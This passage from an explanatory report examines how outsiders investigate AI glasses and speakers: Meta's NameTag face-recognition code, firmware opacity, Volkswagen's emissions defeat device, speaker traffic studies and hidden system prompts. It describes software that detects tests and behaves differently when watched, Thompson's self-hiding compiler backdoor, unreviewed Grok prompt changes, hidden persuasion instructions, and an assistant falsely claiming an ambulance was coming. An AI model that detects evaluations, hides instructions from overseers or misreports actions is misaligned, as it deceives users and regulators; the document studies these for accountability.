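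The researcher also did not see Meta send any names or faces to the phone on the test account. Meta could have filled the database remotely, because it belonged to a system that the company uses to synchronize data between devices. The most important question about NameTag, whose faces it would recognize, therefore remains unanswered. A database of a wearer's close friends, who had agreed to take part, would raise much smaller problems than one that drew on the profiles of everybody on Facebook. The app contained a panel called "Connections", which suggests people the wearer knows, but the name alone is not enough to establish that.

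A single ordinary account also cannot show what other accounts could do. Meta might have remotely enabled the feature for some employees or testers, as is common with unfinished software, or for nobody.

PPC Land writes that WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that someone could manually trigger the software to identify people the glasses had encountered before. That is compatible with Buchodi's account, because researchers, not customers, use manual triggers.

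Meta removed the code in late June 2026, after which researchers could no longer reproduce the result. Outsiders can check the removal by unpacking the new version of the app, so it is one of the easier claims in this case to verify. But it gives little assurance about the future, because the phone had downloaded the three models from Meta separately from the app, and Meta could deliver them again.

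Sales staff are instructed to say that the glasses contain no facial recognition technology, and the affair also shows how that statement could mislead customers. In June it could have been literally true, since the models were on the phone and not in the frame. But a customer who heard it was unlikely to guess that the app needed to run the glasses contained working recognition software. Claims that a feature is absent are more useful when the company specifies whether they cover the app and the servers, and whether "absent" means missing or switched off.

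### Why Hamburg found less

The Hamburg study appeared three months after these reports but describes only empty tables. PPC Land suggests that the Hamburg team tested a fixed version of the software, while the other researchers caught a feature that existed briefly. This is plausible, but PPC Land does not identify the version of the app that the Hamburg team tested, so the explanation remains unproven.

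More than one explanation fits the dates. The team was testing the app in autumn 2025, before the components arrived in January, so if it looked for facial recognition only then, there was less to find. It was still requesting data from Meta in March and April 2026, when the components were in the app. If it examined the app's files again then, it may have overlooked the components, or Meta may not have sent the models to that phone.

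The Hamburg team found the face tables in the app's main database, but in Buchodi's experiment the recognition software used a separate database that belonged to the synchronization system. The Hamburg tables may therefore have had nothing to do with NameTag.

Hamburg found no evidence that face recognition was active, and neither did Buchodi on an ordinary account. Buchodi also showed that the software would work if somebody started it. Investigators who report that an app does not recognize faces should give the version number, the date and the type of account, because any of these can change the result.

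### Six models in the Netherlands

The Dutch data protection authority published its own tests of six models of AI camera glasses, *RAN special: AI-camerabrillen onder de loep*, on November 19, 2026. The tests included checks of the recording lights, where the glasses sent data, and security flaws. The authority does not name the models, so nobody can use its results as evidence about Meta or any other brand.

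The authority also simulated emergencies with two of the models. One assistant falsely replied that an ambulance was on its way. An injured person who believed this might wait instead of calling for help.

The emergency test concerns what an assistant refuses or allows, which the Hamburg team hardly examined. It also required no access to firmware or servers, because a tester only needs to describe an emergency, note the reply and check whether anyone has called an ambulance.

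The test's simplicity also limits what it can explain. The model may have invented the ambulance, as language models sometimes invent details to continue a conversation plausibly. The company may have given it no instructions about emergencies, or instructions that it failed to follow. The assistant may also have tried to use a calling function that did not work. As with a refusal, the reply alone does not reveal the cause. Tests on two models also cannot show how common such answers are.

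Because the models are anonymous, owners cannot find out whether their own glasses gave the false answer. Other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same product or check in a few months whether the company has corrected it. Withholding a name can be justified while a security flaw remains open, since attackers might exploit it. That argument is much weaker in the ambulance case, where the people most at risk are owners who don't know about the problem.

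### What the reviewers in Kenya saw

None of these investigators could follow a picture once it reached the company's servers. The best public account of what happens there comes from people who worked with the pictures. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation on February 27, 2026, that it had carried out with another Swedish newspaper, Göteborgs-Posten, according to *Meta Ray-Ban* (Milan, 2026). In it, contractors in Kenya described reviewing footage from the glasses that included intimate scenes.

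Meta replied that it filters the pictures first, and the contractors said that the filter sometimes failed. These statements may both be true, since a filter can work on most pictures and still miss some. Outsiders would need to know how many it misses to judge the filter, and Meta has not published that figure.

Meta also replied that the light always comes on when the glasses capture images. That can help people nearby notice that the camera is on, but it doesn't inform them or the wearer that a contractor on another continent may later look at the picture. Many wearers had probably never thought about this, even though Meta's privacy notice mentions trained reviewers.

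The contractors knew that people opened pictures from the glasses because opening them was their job. No examination of the glasses could have shown this. The Hamburg team could establish that the app sent encrypted data to Meta, and with better tools it might have identified which transmissions contained pictures, but it still would not have learned that a person opened them.

The reviewers' testimony is also limited. They see the material that the company assigns to them, which may not be typical of everything wearers record. They can describe a picture's contents, but usually cannot tell whether the wearer took it on purpose, triggered the camera by accident or forgot that the glasses were on. A few people's recollections are not enough to calculate what share of all pictures is intimate. The reviewers also knew the filter only as it was when they did the work, and Meta can change it at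 any time.

Witnesses are also an unreliable way to monitor a company because they have to be willing to speak, often against their own interests. These workers can no longer see what reaches Meta's reviewers because their employer lost its contract with Meta, so journalists will need to find others to learn whether anything has improved. The story did lead to an inquiry by Britain's data protection regulator and a class action by customers in the United States, as *Meta Faces UK And US Investigations Over AI Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* reports.

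### What each investigation could reach

| Investigation | Access | Main findings | Unanswered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg data protection commissioner, September 2026 | Dismantled first-generation glasses, companion app, network traffic, data exports from Meta | Light hard to see in daylight, and dim or dark during AI questions; empty face tables; two logs that owners must delete separately | What does the memory chip contain? What was in the encrypted traffic? Does deletion on Meta's servers work? |
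| Consumentenbond, 2026 | Its own tests of the glasses | Light not noticeable enough and easy to cover | At what distance do people stop noticing the light? |
| Independent test reported by TechRadar, September 2026 | Glasses with updated firmware | Recording stops when someone covers the light | Does the sensor detect every kind of covering? |
| Buchodi on NameTag, June 2026 | One version of the Android app and an ordinary account | Complete face-recognition software that worked when the researcher started it | Did Meta enable it for anyone? Whose faces would the database have contained? |
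| WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on NameTag, June 2026 | Software for Meta's glasses | Recognition software that someone could trigger manually | Why did Meta build it, and will it return? |
| Dutch data protection authority, November 2026 | Six unnamed models; simulated emergencies on two | Security flaws; one assistant falsely replied that an ambulance was coming | Which products were they? What caused the false answer, and how often does it occur? |
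| Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, February 2026 | Contractors who reviewed pictures for Meta | Reviewers saw intimate footage, and the filter sometimes failed | How often does the filter fail? How many such pictures reach reviewers now? |

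## Why can't outsiders confirm what closed firmware does?

The Hamburg team could not read the memory chip in Meta's glasses, so it had no copy of the firmware to examine. Even with a copy, an inspector faces several obstacles, most of which also protect the owner from attackers.

### Compiled and encrypted firmware

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into numerical instructions for a particular chip, and the device contains only the translation. The translation drops most of the names and comments that explained the source code. A line that meant "if the camera is on, turn on the light" might become a few instructions that copy a number from one memory address to another. Specialists can often work out what such instructions do, but it takes a long time, and in a large program they can easily miss a function that rarely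 runs.

Manufacturers often also encrypt firmware and keep the key inside the device, so someone who copies the file gets what looks like random data. This protects the company's trade secrets and gives the owner some protection, because criminals can't search the code for security flaws as easily. It also shuts out researchers who would have reported the flaws, and anyone who wants to check whether the camera can run with its recording light off.

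### Signed software

An inspector could learn a lot by changing the firmware slightly, for example to make a pair of glasses log every picture they send. Firmware signing prevents this because the device would not run the altered version.

Owners have good reason to want signature checks. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) points out that an attacker who compromises the software on a smart speaker, such as a Google Home Mini or an Amazon Echo Dot, can turn it into a listening device. Without signature checks, a jealous partner who had a few minutes alone with the speaker might be able to do the same.

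However, a signature only shows who approved the software. If a company approved a version that recorded more than the company disclosed, the device would still install it.

### Encrypted traffic

AI devices encrypt what they send so that a neighbor on the same Wi-Fi network or the owner's internet provider can't listen to a request or look at a photo, but the encryption also keeps the owner from reading the traffic. On a laptop, people can usually install software that shows what a program sends before it is encrypted. Speakers and glasses rarely allow this, and owners can't add such software themselves because the devices accept only software signed by the manufacturer.

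### Remote switches and updates

Remote switches can make two devices with identical firmware behave differently, which is why researchers could not tell whether Meta had enabled NameTag for anyone. The switches also let a company withdraw a faulty feature from every device within minutes, or try a new one on a small group first so that a mistake affects fewer people.

Testing more devices helps less than one might expect. If a company turns on a feature for a randomly chosen fraction *p* of accounts, a laboratory with *n* accounts has a probability of

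1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

of including at least one that has it. For a feature that 1% of accounts have, ten test accounts give the laboratory a chance of just under 10%. It would need about 300 for a 95% chance. If the company chooses accounts by some other rule, such as employment at the company, even 300 might not be enough.

Automatic updates fix security flaws that most owners would never hear about, but they also make test results out of date. In less than two weeks, new firmware had outdated the Hamburg study's finding about covering the light partway through a video. That update was an improvement, and the company announced it. A change for the worse could arrive the same way, described as general enhancements.

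An inspector can keep a device offline to preserve the version under test, but then a cloud assistant stops working. Some devices also don't allow earlier firmware to be reinstalled, because it contains known security flaws. The inspector may then be unable to repeat a test on the version that produced the original result.

### Why published source code would not settle the matter

If a company published its source code, outsiders could look for mistakes and undisclosed functions. They still could not be sure that the device runs that code, because the company might publish one version and ship another, deliberately or carelessly. An inspector could compile the published code and compare the result with the program in the device, but the two files often differ for innocent reasons, such as a different compiler version. Reproducible builds remove those differences, so a mismatch would suggest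 that the device's program was not made from the published code.

A deeper problem is that the compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, can be compromised. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed that source code with nothing malicious in it can compile into a malicious program.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use the old version to compile the new one. The argument depends on this practice, because it lets a compiler contain information that no longer appears in its source code. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol for a vertical tab. A programmer first defines the symbol in the compiler's source code as character number 11 and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the number with an instruction to use whatever value the existing compiler gives the symbol,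 and every later version will inherit the 11.

Thompson then used the same technique to hide a backdoor. He changed a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source code. After that, clean source code for both the compiler and the login program still produced a login program with a backdoor.

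Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would be harder to detect at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a chip.

This argument shows what is missing when a company offers its source code as proof. Outsiders also need evidence that the published code produced the program and that the device is running that program. Remote attestation is meant to provide the second kind of evidence. Taken literally, the argument would rule out trusting almost any computer, since nobody builds one entirely alone. A company that wanted its glasses to record in secret would also have much easier ways to do it than corrupting a compiler.

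### How Volkswagen's software recognized a test

Volkswagen sold cars whose firmware behaved differently during emissions tests. The cars were four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, put the number in the United States at nearly half a million. The software turned on the full emissions controls only during a test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

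In an official test, the car stands on rollers while its wheels follow a published pattern of speeds. The main American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the pattern lets different laboratories repeat the test fairly, but it means carmakers also know exactly what a test looks like.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out how the software used this information. The engine's computer measured the time *t* since the car had first exceeded a certain speed, and the distance *d* that it had covered. For each known test *i*, the software stored a lower and an upper limit on distance. The drive could be test *i* only as long as

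*d*_lower,*i*(*t*) ≤ *d*(*t*) ≤ *d*_upper,*i*(*t*).

If the car went outside these limits even once, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the drive. Later versions checked up to seven patterns. A driver who spent half an hour in a traffic jam, for example, would have covered too little distance to match any of them. Once the software had ruled out every pattern, it switched the engine to its road settings.

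By default, the software treated each drive as a test. Mistaking a test for an ordinary drive could have made the car fail, while the opposite error only made it run cleanly for longer than Volkswagen wanted. The road settings changed the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculating more exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which loads the filter more heavily. Volkswagen's incentive was therefore partly to make its filters last longer.

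Bosch, which made the engine computer, called the signal that controlled all this the "acoustic condition" in its documentation, a name that does not suggest emissions. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. Bosch wrote it, and each carmaker chose the values for its own models. Someone who read only the code would have seen that it could compare a drive with stored curves, but would have needed Volkswagen's values to see that the curves matched official tests.

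### How a road test exposed the gap

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000, a small sum by the standards of the car industry.

Gregory Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times. In a laboratory, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometer, at most about half the limit. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the engineers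 started the road tests with the engines warm.

The report did not name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The third car met the standard on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on the hilly one. The engineers had established that two cars were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, but they could not determine why with their instruments.

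Regulators needed more than a year to get the explanation. In September 2015, after the federal and Californian agencies demanded an answer, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second group of settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

Contag and colleagues found four firmware versions for the Passat, apparently released in December 2014, that also checked the angle of the steering wheel. A car on rollers can complete a test without anyone turning the wheel. With this update, Volkswagen made the deception more precise while California was already investigating its emissions.

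Contag and colleagues could study the firmware only because copies were available. They downloaded some from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and got others from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. The enthusiasts had also traded technical documents that appeared to come from Bosch. Using these documents, the researchers wrote a program that searched 926 firmware files and flagged a possible defeat device in 406. They estimate that such analysis is at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers.

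The search worked because the researchers knew what to look for. It would have missed the simpler mechanism they found by hand in a Fiat 500X. That mechanism made the car clean out its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, which is longer than many official tests last. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its cars detected tests.

### What carries over to AI devices

None of the 2026 investigations of Meta's glasses reported that the glasses detected a test and changed their behavior. This is technically possible, however, and an AI device has more information than a car that it could use to detect a test. Researchers typically use new accounts with no contacts or history, because a clean account makes an experiment easier to repeat. They also reset the device to its factory settings and play the same recording many times. Few real owners behave like this, so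 a company's servers could easily recognize the pattern.

Regulators responded to the Volkswagen scandal by making tests less predictable. The EPA told carmakers that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) proposed a seven-step method for finding them through vehicle tests, without reading the code. Researchers who study AI devices could similarly change their test scripts between rounds and compare laboratory results with those from volunteers' own speakers or glasses.

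If a device behaved differently in a laboratory than in ordinary use, that would not prove that the company was cheating. After the diesel emissions scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded a limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan. The law allows some exemptions, for instance to protect an engine from damage, and the carmakers claimed that these covered their software. A smart speaker might behave differently in a laboratory because the room echoes or because the company has assigned the account to another test group.

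The comparison with cars also has limits. A carmaker must pass an official emissions test before it can sell a model, so it has a lot to gain by passing. A device company gains less by detecting a university's unannounced test, although it might want to avoid bad publicity. Outsiders can also measure a car's nitrogen oxides in grams and compare the result with a legal limit, but encrypted traffic gives them nothing so definite to measure.

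The most important difference is where the software runs. Volkswagen's test detection and road settings were both stored in the car, so copies of the firmware preserved the evidence for years. If a company ran its test detection on its servers, it could change the device's behavior from there and later delete the code, leaving researchers no firmware file to search.

### What traffic measurements can still show

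Two studies of older smart speakers show how much researchers can learn without decrypting anything. Both predate the generative AI assistants that now run on these speakers, so their numbers apply to the products as they were then.

To test for accidental activations, Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television, containing more than a million words, to seven smart speakers that had four different assistants between them. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain.

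To detect an activation, the team used three kinds of evidence. A camera watched for the speaker's light, the logs that Amazon and Google give their customers listed recordings on the companies' servers, and a router measured the traffic. To interpret the traffic, the researchers first left each speaker alone for a week and noted the highest background rate, *B*_max. They then asked it a short question at least 135 times and noted the peak rate each time. The lowest of these peaks was *A*_min. They set the threshold for an activation halfway between the two:

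*X* = (*A*_min + *B*_max) / 2.

For the Google Home Mini, background traffic never exceeded 41.7 kilobytes per second and every question produced a peak of at least 50.5, so a threshold of 46.1 separated the two. The method failed for Apple's HomePod because its background traffic reached 145.9 kilobytes per second, while a question could produce a peak of only 6.9.

The highest rate for any one speaker on a single show was 0.95 accidental activations an hour, for a second-generation Echo Dot with "Echo" as its wake word during *Riverdale*. The averages were lower. Most activations lasted a few seconds, but one in ten on the HomePod lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture part of a private conversation. The researchers found no evidence of secret wake words.

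Most of the accidental activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repetitions, so a short test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a speaker does not wake by mistake. The Echo Dots also reacted less often when the researchers replayed the same dialogue months later. Amazon may have been changing how the speakers detected the wake word, but the researchers could not confirm this from outside.

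With several kinds of evidence, the team could also check the companies' own records. For the Amazon and Google speakers, the logs matched the camera footage for at least 96% of accidental activations. In four cases a speaker lit up but the log had no entry, so an owner who had only the log could not have known about them. In three of those cases, the traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. Either the logs were incomplete or the companies had not kept the recordings. Four cases are too few to suggest secret recording on any scale, and Dubois and colleagues did not consider it a significant risk.

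The study would probably have missed a speaker that recorded with its light off and sent the audio later in small pieces. The researchers treated their count as a minimum for reasons like this.

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022) studied what happens to data after it reaches a company. They set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and a different interest, such as fashion or pets. For each interest, they installed and talked to 50 popular skills, voice apps mostly made by other companies. A tenth account used no skills and served as a control.

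The traffic showed that 446 of the 450 skills contacted Amazon and 31 contacted third parties, some of them advertising and tracking services. It did not show what Amazon did with the information, because the contents were encrypted and Amazon handled most of the communication between users and skills. The list of servers had also changed since a 2021 study, which had not reported four of the Amazon domains the speakers contacted.

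The researchers therefore looked for effects outside the speaker. They logged in to each Amazon account in a web browser and visited sites where advertisers' bids to show an ad are visible in the browser. Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids, but after the researchers talked to the skills, six of the nine accounts attracted significantly higher bids than the control. The median bid for the pet-themed account was about five times the control's.

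The study also reports bids up to 30 times the control's average, but that figure comes from the health and fitness account, whose bids overall were not significantly higher than the control's. The evidence from the six other accounts is stronger. When the researchers asked Amazon for the data it held on the accounts, the company also returned lists of advertising interests for three of them. The list for the fashion account included fashion and beauty products.

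This approach works when a company's use of data has a visible effect, such as targeted ads. It would not reveal whether a contractor had listened to a recording or the company had used it to train a model. The study examined only which skills people installed and used, so it did not show that Amazon used the sound of their voices for advertising.

When Iqbal and colleagues did the research, Amazon's policies said it collected data from conversations with Alexa but did not clearly say that it used the data to target ads. After the researchers released an early version of the paper, Amazon added this disclosure to its Alexa privacy pages.

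## What is known about the standing instructions given to these assistants?

System prompts are harder to study from outside than network traffic or a recording light. A cloud assistant's prompt usually stays on the company's servers, so researchers who measure traffic at a router don't see it. The public record is mostly files that Apple left in a test release, texts that xAI and Anthropic published, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, and alleged leaks.

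### What a system prompt can do

A language model draws on its whole input for each answer, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, so a few sentences in the system prompt can affect everything the assistant says.

The prompt on a pair of glasses could give the assistant a name and a cheerful manner. It could also contain instructions to change the subject when someone asks about an election, or to mention a partner's shops when the wearer wants to buy something. If the model can operate the camera, the prompt could include rules for when to take a picture. These are examples of what the technique allows, and Meta has not confirmed any of them for its glasses.

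OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains how instructions rank when they conflict. Root rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System instructions from OpenAI rank second and can vary with the product and with user characteristics such as age. Instructions from developers, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models, rank third, followed by the user's requests. Guidelines rank last, and context is enough to override them. If a device maker using one of these models told the assistant not to discuss a competitor's products, the device's owner could not cancel that instruction by asking.

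According to the document, developers may not know that OpenAI has added system messages, or what those messages contain. A company that builds a device on another company's model may therefore be unable to give a full account of the assistant's instructions, even if it wants to.

### What else steers the answer

Even a complete and genuine prompt would explain only part of an assistant's behavior, because training, filters and retrieved text also shape what it says. When a wearer asks about a restaurant, for example, the assistant may search the web and add the results to the model's input, so an edit to a web page can change the answer.

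Stored memories have a similar effect. Two owners with identical prompts can get different recommendations because one mentioned a nut allergy last month. OpenAI added rules on memory to its Model Spec in October 2026. The model should not use a memory merely because it is available, and preferences it has inferred never outrank explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In one example, the model must not reveal a user's pregnancy, which she has told it about, when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The same problem would arise with a speaker that answers aloud in front of guests.

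The new rules also require the model to answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. That would help owners if models complied, but owners have no independent way to check the answers.

### Apple's instruction files

The software developer Willison (2024) reported in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* that in the summer of 2024 a Reddit user found what looked like system prompts in the first test release of macOS 15.1, Apple's operating system for computers. They were for Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. Tsai reported in *Apple’s Hidden AI Prompts* that there were 29 files, several of which contained a few sentences of instructions in plain English.

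Much of the text was mundane. Android Authority reported that it specified the format and length of the output, prohibited negative or sexual themes, and barred the model from answering questions in emails it was summarizing. If an email asks "Are you free on Friday?", the summary should mention the question, because a model that answered it would be inventing a reply.

Other instructions involved more editorial judgment. Apple told the model not to write religious, political or sad stories, according to a MacRumors report reposted on thenote.app as *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered In macOS Beta*. This instruction probably applied to the feature that turns photos into themed "memories". If so, someone who used it with pictures of a funeral might have noticed an oddly upbeat result without knowing why.

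Apple also told the model "Do not hallucinate", meaning it should not make things up. Some experts doubted that a model can reliably follow such an instruction, according to heise online's *AI*. Outsiders who read the instruction learn what Apple wanted, but not how often the feature invents facts.

The prompts may also work with adapters, small additions that adapt a model to a particular task. Willison noted that a company can tune an adapter to work with one prompt. In that case, a researcher who gave Apple's text to a different model would not see how Apple's feature behaves.

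These files are nevertheless among the best evidence about any company's hidden instructions, because they were stored on people's computers and did not depend on a model's output. Anyone with the same release could look at them. Apple presumably included them because some of its models ran on the computer, so their instructions had to be there too.

The files are weak evidence about Apple's current devices. They came from a test release for computers, more than two years before HomeView, and Apple has since announced a move to models based on Google's Gemini. A search of the display's software would not find any instructions that Apple keeps on its servers.

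### Changes to Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published more about its prompts than most of its competitors, largely because of its mistakes. In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed an instruction telling xAI's assistant, Grok, to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025). Users could identify the cause because xAI let them see the prompt.

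On May 14, 2025, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa, according to The Decoder (2025). xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policies, IT-Online reported. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing website GitHub, add checks on changes, and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

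Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. These were later blamed on a prompt containing a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in xAI's published prompt history. He called the company's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested that the public copy should update automatically whenever xAI started using a new prompt.

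Either xAI had used a prompt it had not published, or its explanation of the incident was wrong. In both cases, someone who relied on the GitHub copy would have misunderstood what had happened. A published prompt therefore does not prove which prompt is in use. To prove that, a company would need to provide evidence from its servers, which is one aim of verifiable private clouds.

Publication was still useful, because Willison could spot the discrepancy only by comparing the explanation with a public history. Outsiders can't make that comparison if a company publishes nothing.

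### Grok in Tesla cars

Tesla began adding Grok to its cars in July 2025. EVXL's *Tesla Rolls Out Grok AI Integration in Vehicles with 2025.26 Software Update* (2025) quotes Tesla as saying that xAI processes the conversations and that they remain anonymous to Tesla. Responsibility is split between two companies, as it is with the glasses that Samsung and Google are developing.

The prompts xAI published did not clearly cover Tesla's cars. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists what the collection included in November 2025, namely prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 on xAI's website and on X, and two features on X, plus the text xAI adds when other developers use its models. The list had no entry for Tesla. On GitHub, xAI described the collection as prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X. The cars might use one of these prompts, perhaps with additions,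 but outsiders could not have determined that from the list.

Grok can behave very differently within the same car. According to WhichCar, its modes include "Kids Story Time" and "Therapist", and Tesla had not explained how it moderates the adult modes while someone is driving. The Independent's *Tesla rolls out Grok AI assistant to UK and Europe* reports that when Grok reached British and other European cars, its modes for people over 18 included "Unhinged" and "Sexy", and users could also choose among several voices. A company can create modes like these by giving one model different prompts, although Tesla may also use other methods. Parents could judge the children's modes better if they could read the instructions.

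### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic announced on August 26, 2024 that it would publish the system prompts for its assistant, Claude, according to ITPro. Anthropic uses the prompts to give Claude current information, for example about the company's products, and to encourage it to discuss topics factually and objectively.

By late November 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* explained that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The page lacked this explanation in March 2026, so readers then could easily have assumed that the published text applied to every chat in the Claude apps.

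Updates to the prompts for Anthropic's own apps do not apply when other companies connect their products to Claude through its programming interface. Amazon uses Claude as one of the models for Alexa+, but those prompts are not evidence of what Amazon tells Alexa+ to do.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes the behavior the company wants from its models, but not everything it does to produce that behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation." The spec covers the model but not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. It generally describes behavior that OpenAI hopes to reach within about three months.

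OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company said its models did not yet fully reflect it. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the ranking of instructions remained fundamentally the same, and the basic commitments, which OpenAI calls red-line principles, did not change.

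Some of those commitments concern hidden instructions directly. OpenAI says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and that it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised further transparency when system messages or local laws significantly change how its models behave.

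If these commitments apply to OpenAI's planned speaker, owners would have a standard to hold the company to. An owner who noticed the speaker repeatedly recommending one brand of coffee could argue that OpenAI had broken its promise. This would be difficult to prove, because the preference might come from a hidden instruction, the training data, search results or something the owner once said. A company can also keep a promise about its intentions even if its model does something nobody intended.

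### Google, Meta, Amazon and Samsung

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about system prompts for the most advanced models from Google DeepMind or Meta. That assessment concerns the models in general, so either company could still have published instructions for a particular speaker or pair of glasses. It remains unconfirmed whether Amazon publishes any instructions for Alexa+, or Samsung for Galaxy AI.

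### Why leaked prompts are weak evidence

A leaked prompt is often an assistant's own account of its instructions. The model may have copied them accurately, paraphrased them, or mixed them with other text in its input, such as stored memories. It may also have invented them, since its training data probably contained many examples of such prompts. The result can look convincing in any of these cases. Similar text obtained by several people is somewhat better evidence, but the same model can repeat a mistake.

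An alleged prompt for Grok in Tesla cars shows how hard it can be to assess a leak. Shop4Tesla, a blog run by a seller of car accessories, reported that the prompt included an instruction to keep answers short enough to listen to and a statement that Grok could not control music, navigation or driving assistance. Tesla had publicly said much the same about what Grok could not control, so the match does little to authenticate the leak. Someone could have written that part from Tesla's announcement.

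The alleged prompt also became outdated. A Tesla software update in 2026 let Grok handle navigation commands in Europe, and the update initially reached about 1% of vehicles, according to TeslaMagz. For a time, two cars of the same model could have had assistants with different abilities and presumably different instructions, so a genuine prompt from one might have been wrong for the other.

Leaks can still be useful as leads. A researcher who reads that an assistant has orders to avoid a topic can ask about that topic and see whether the assistant avoids it, although this would not prove that the leaked wording was real.

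### What a hidden instruction could achieve

Grok's behavior in May 2025 was easy to notice because the assistant brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A more careful company might influence people without their realizing it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested this with 3,160 people.

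The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and built them a chatbot with features like those of commercial chatbots, including web search and hands-free voice conversations. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week during that period.

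For 1,422 people, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone. The chatbot was to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

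On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction shifted support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the hidden instruction's effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so on this question alone the effect could have been zero. On a broader three-question scale, the hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36.

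The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of the conversations in the first group, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it. Opportunities were rare even though the researchers had chosen a topic related to jobs and money and, after five weeks, had added economic news and suggested questions to the platform to create more of them.

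To estimate the effect on people who received the message, the researchers divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who received it:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the lack of openings cannot be the whole explanation. The hidden messages were also much shorter. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

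The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, while many people in the first group had last seen a hidden message days or weeks before they were surveyed. This timing favored the open conversation, but the hidden messages' effect was still less than a third as large even among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a hidden message within 24 hours of the final survey. The researchers canceled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so it is unknown how long either effect lasted.

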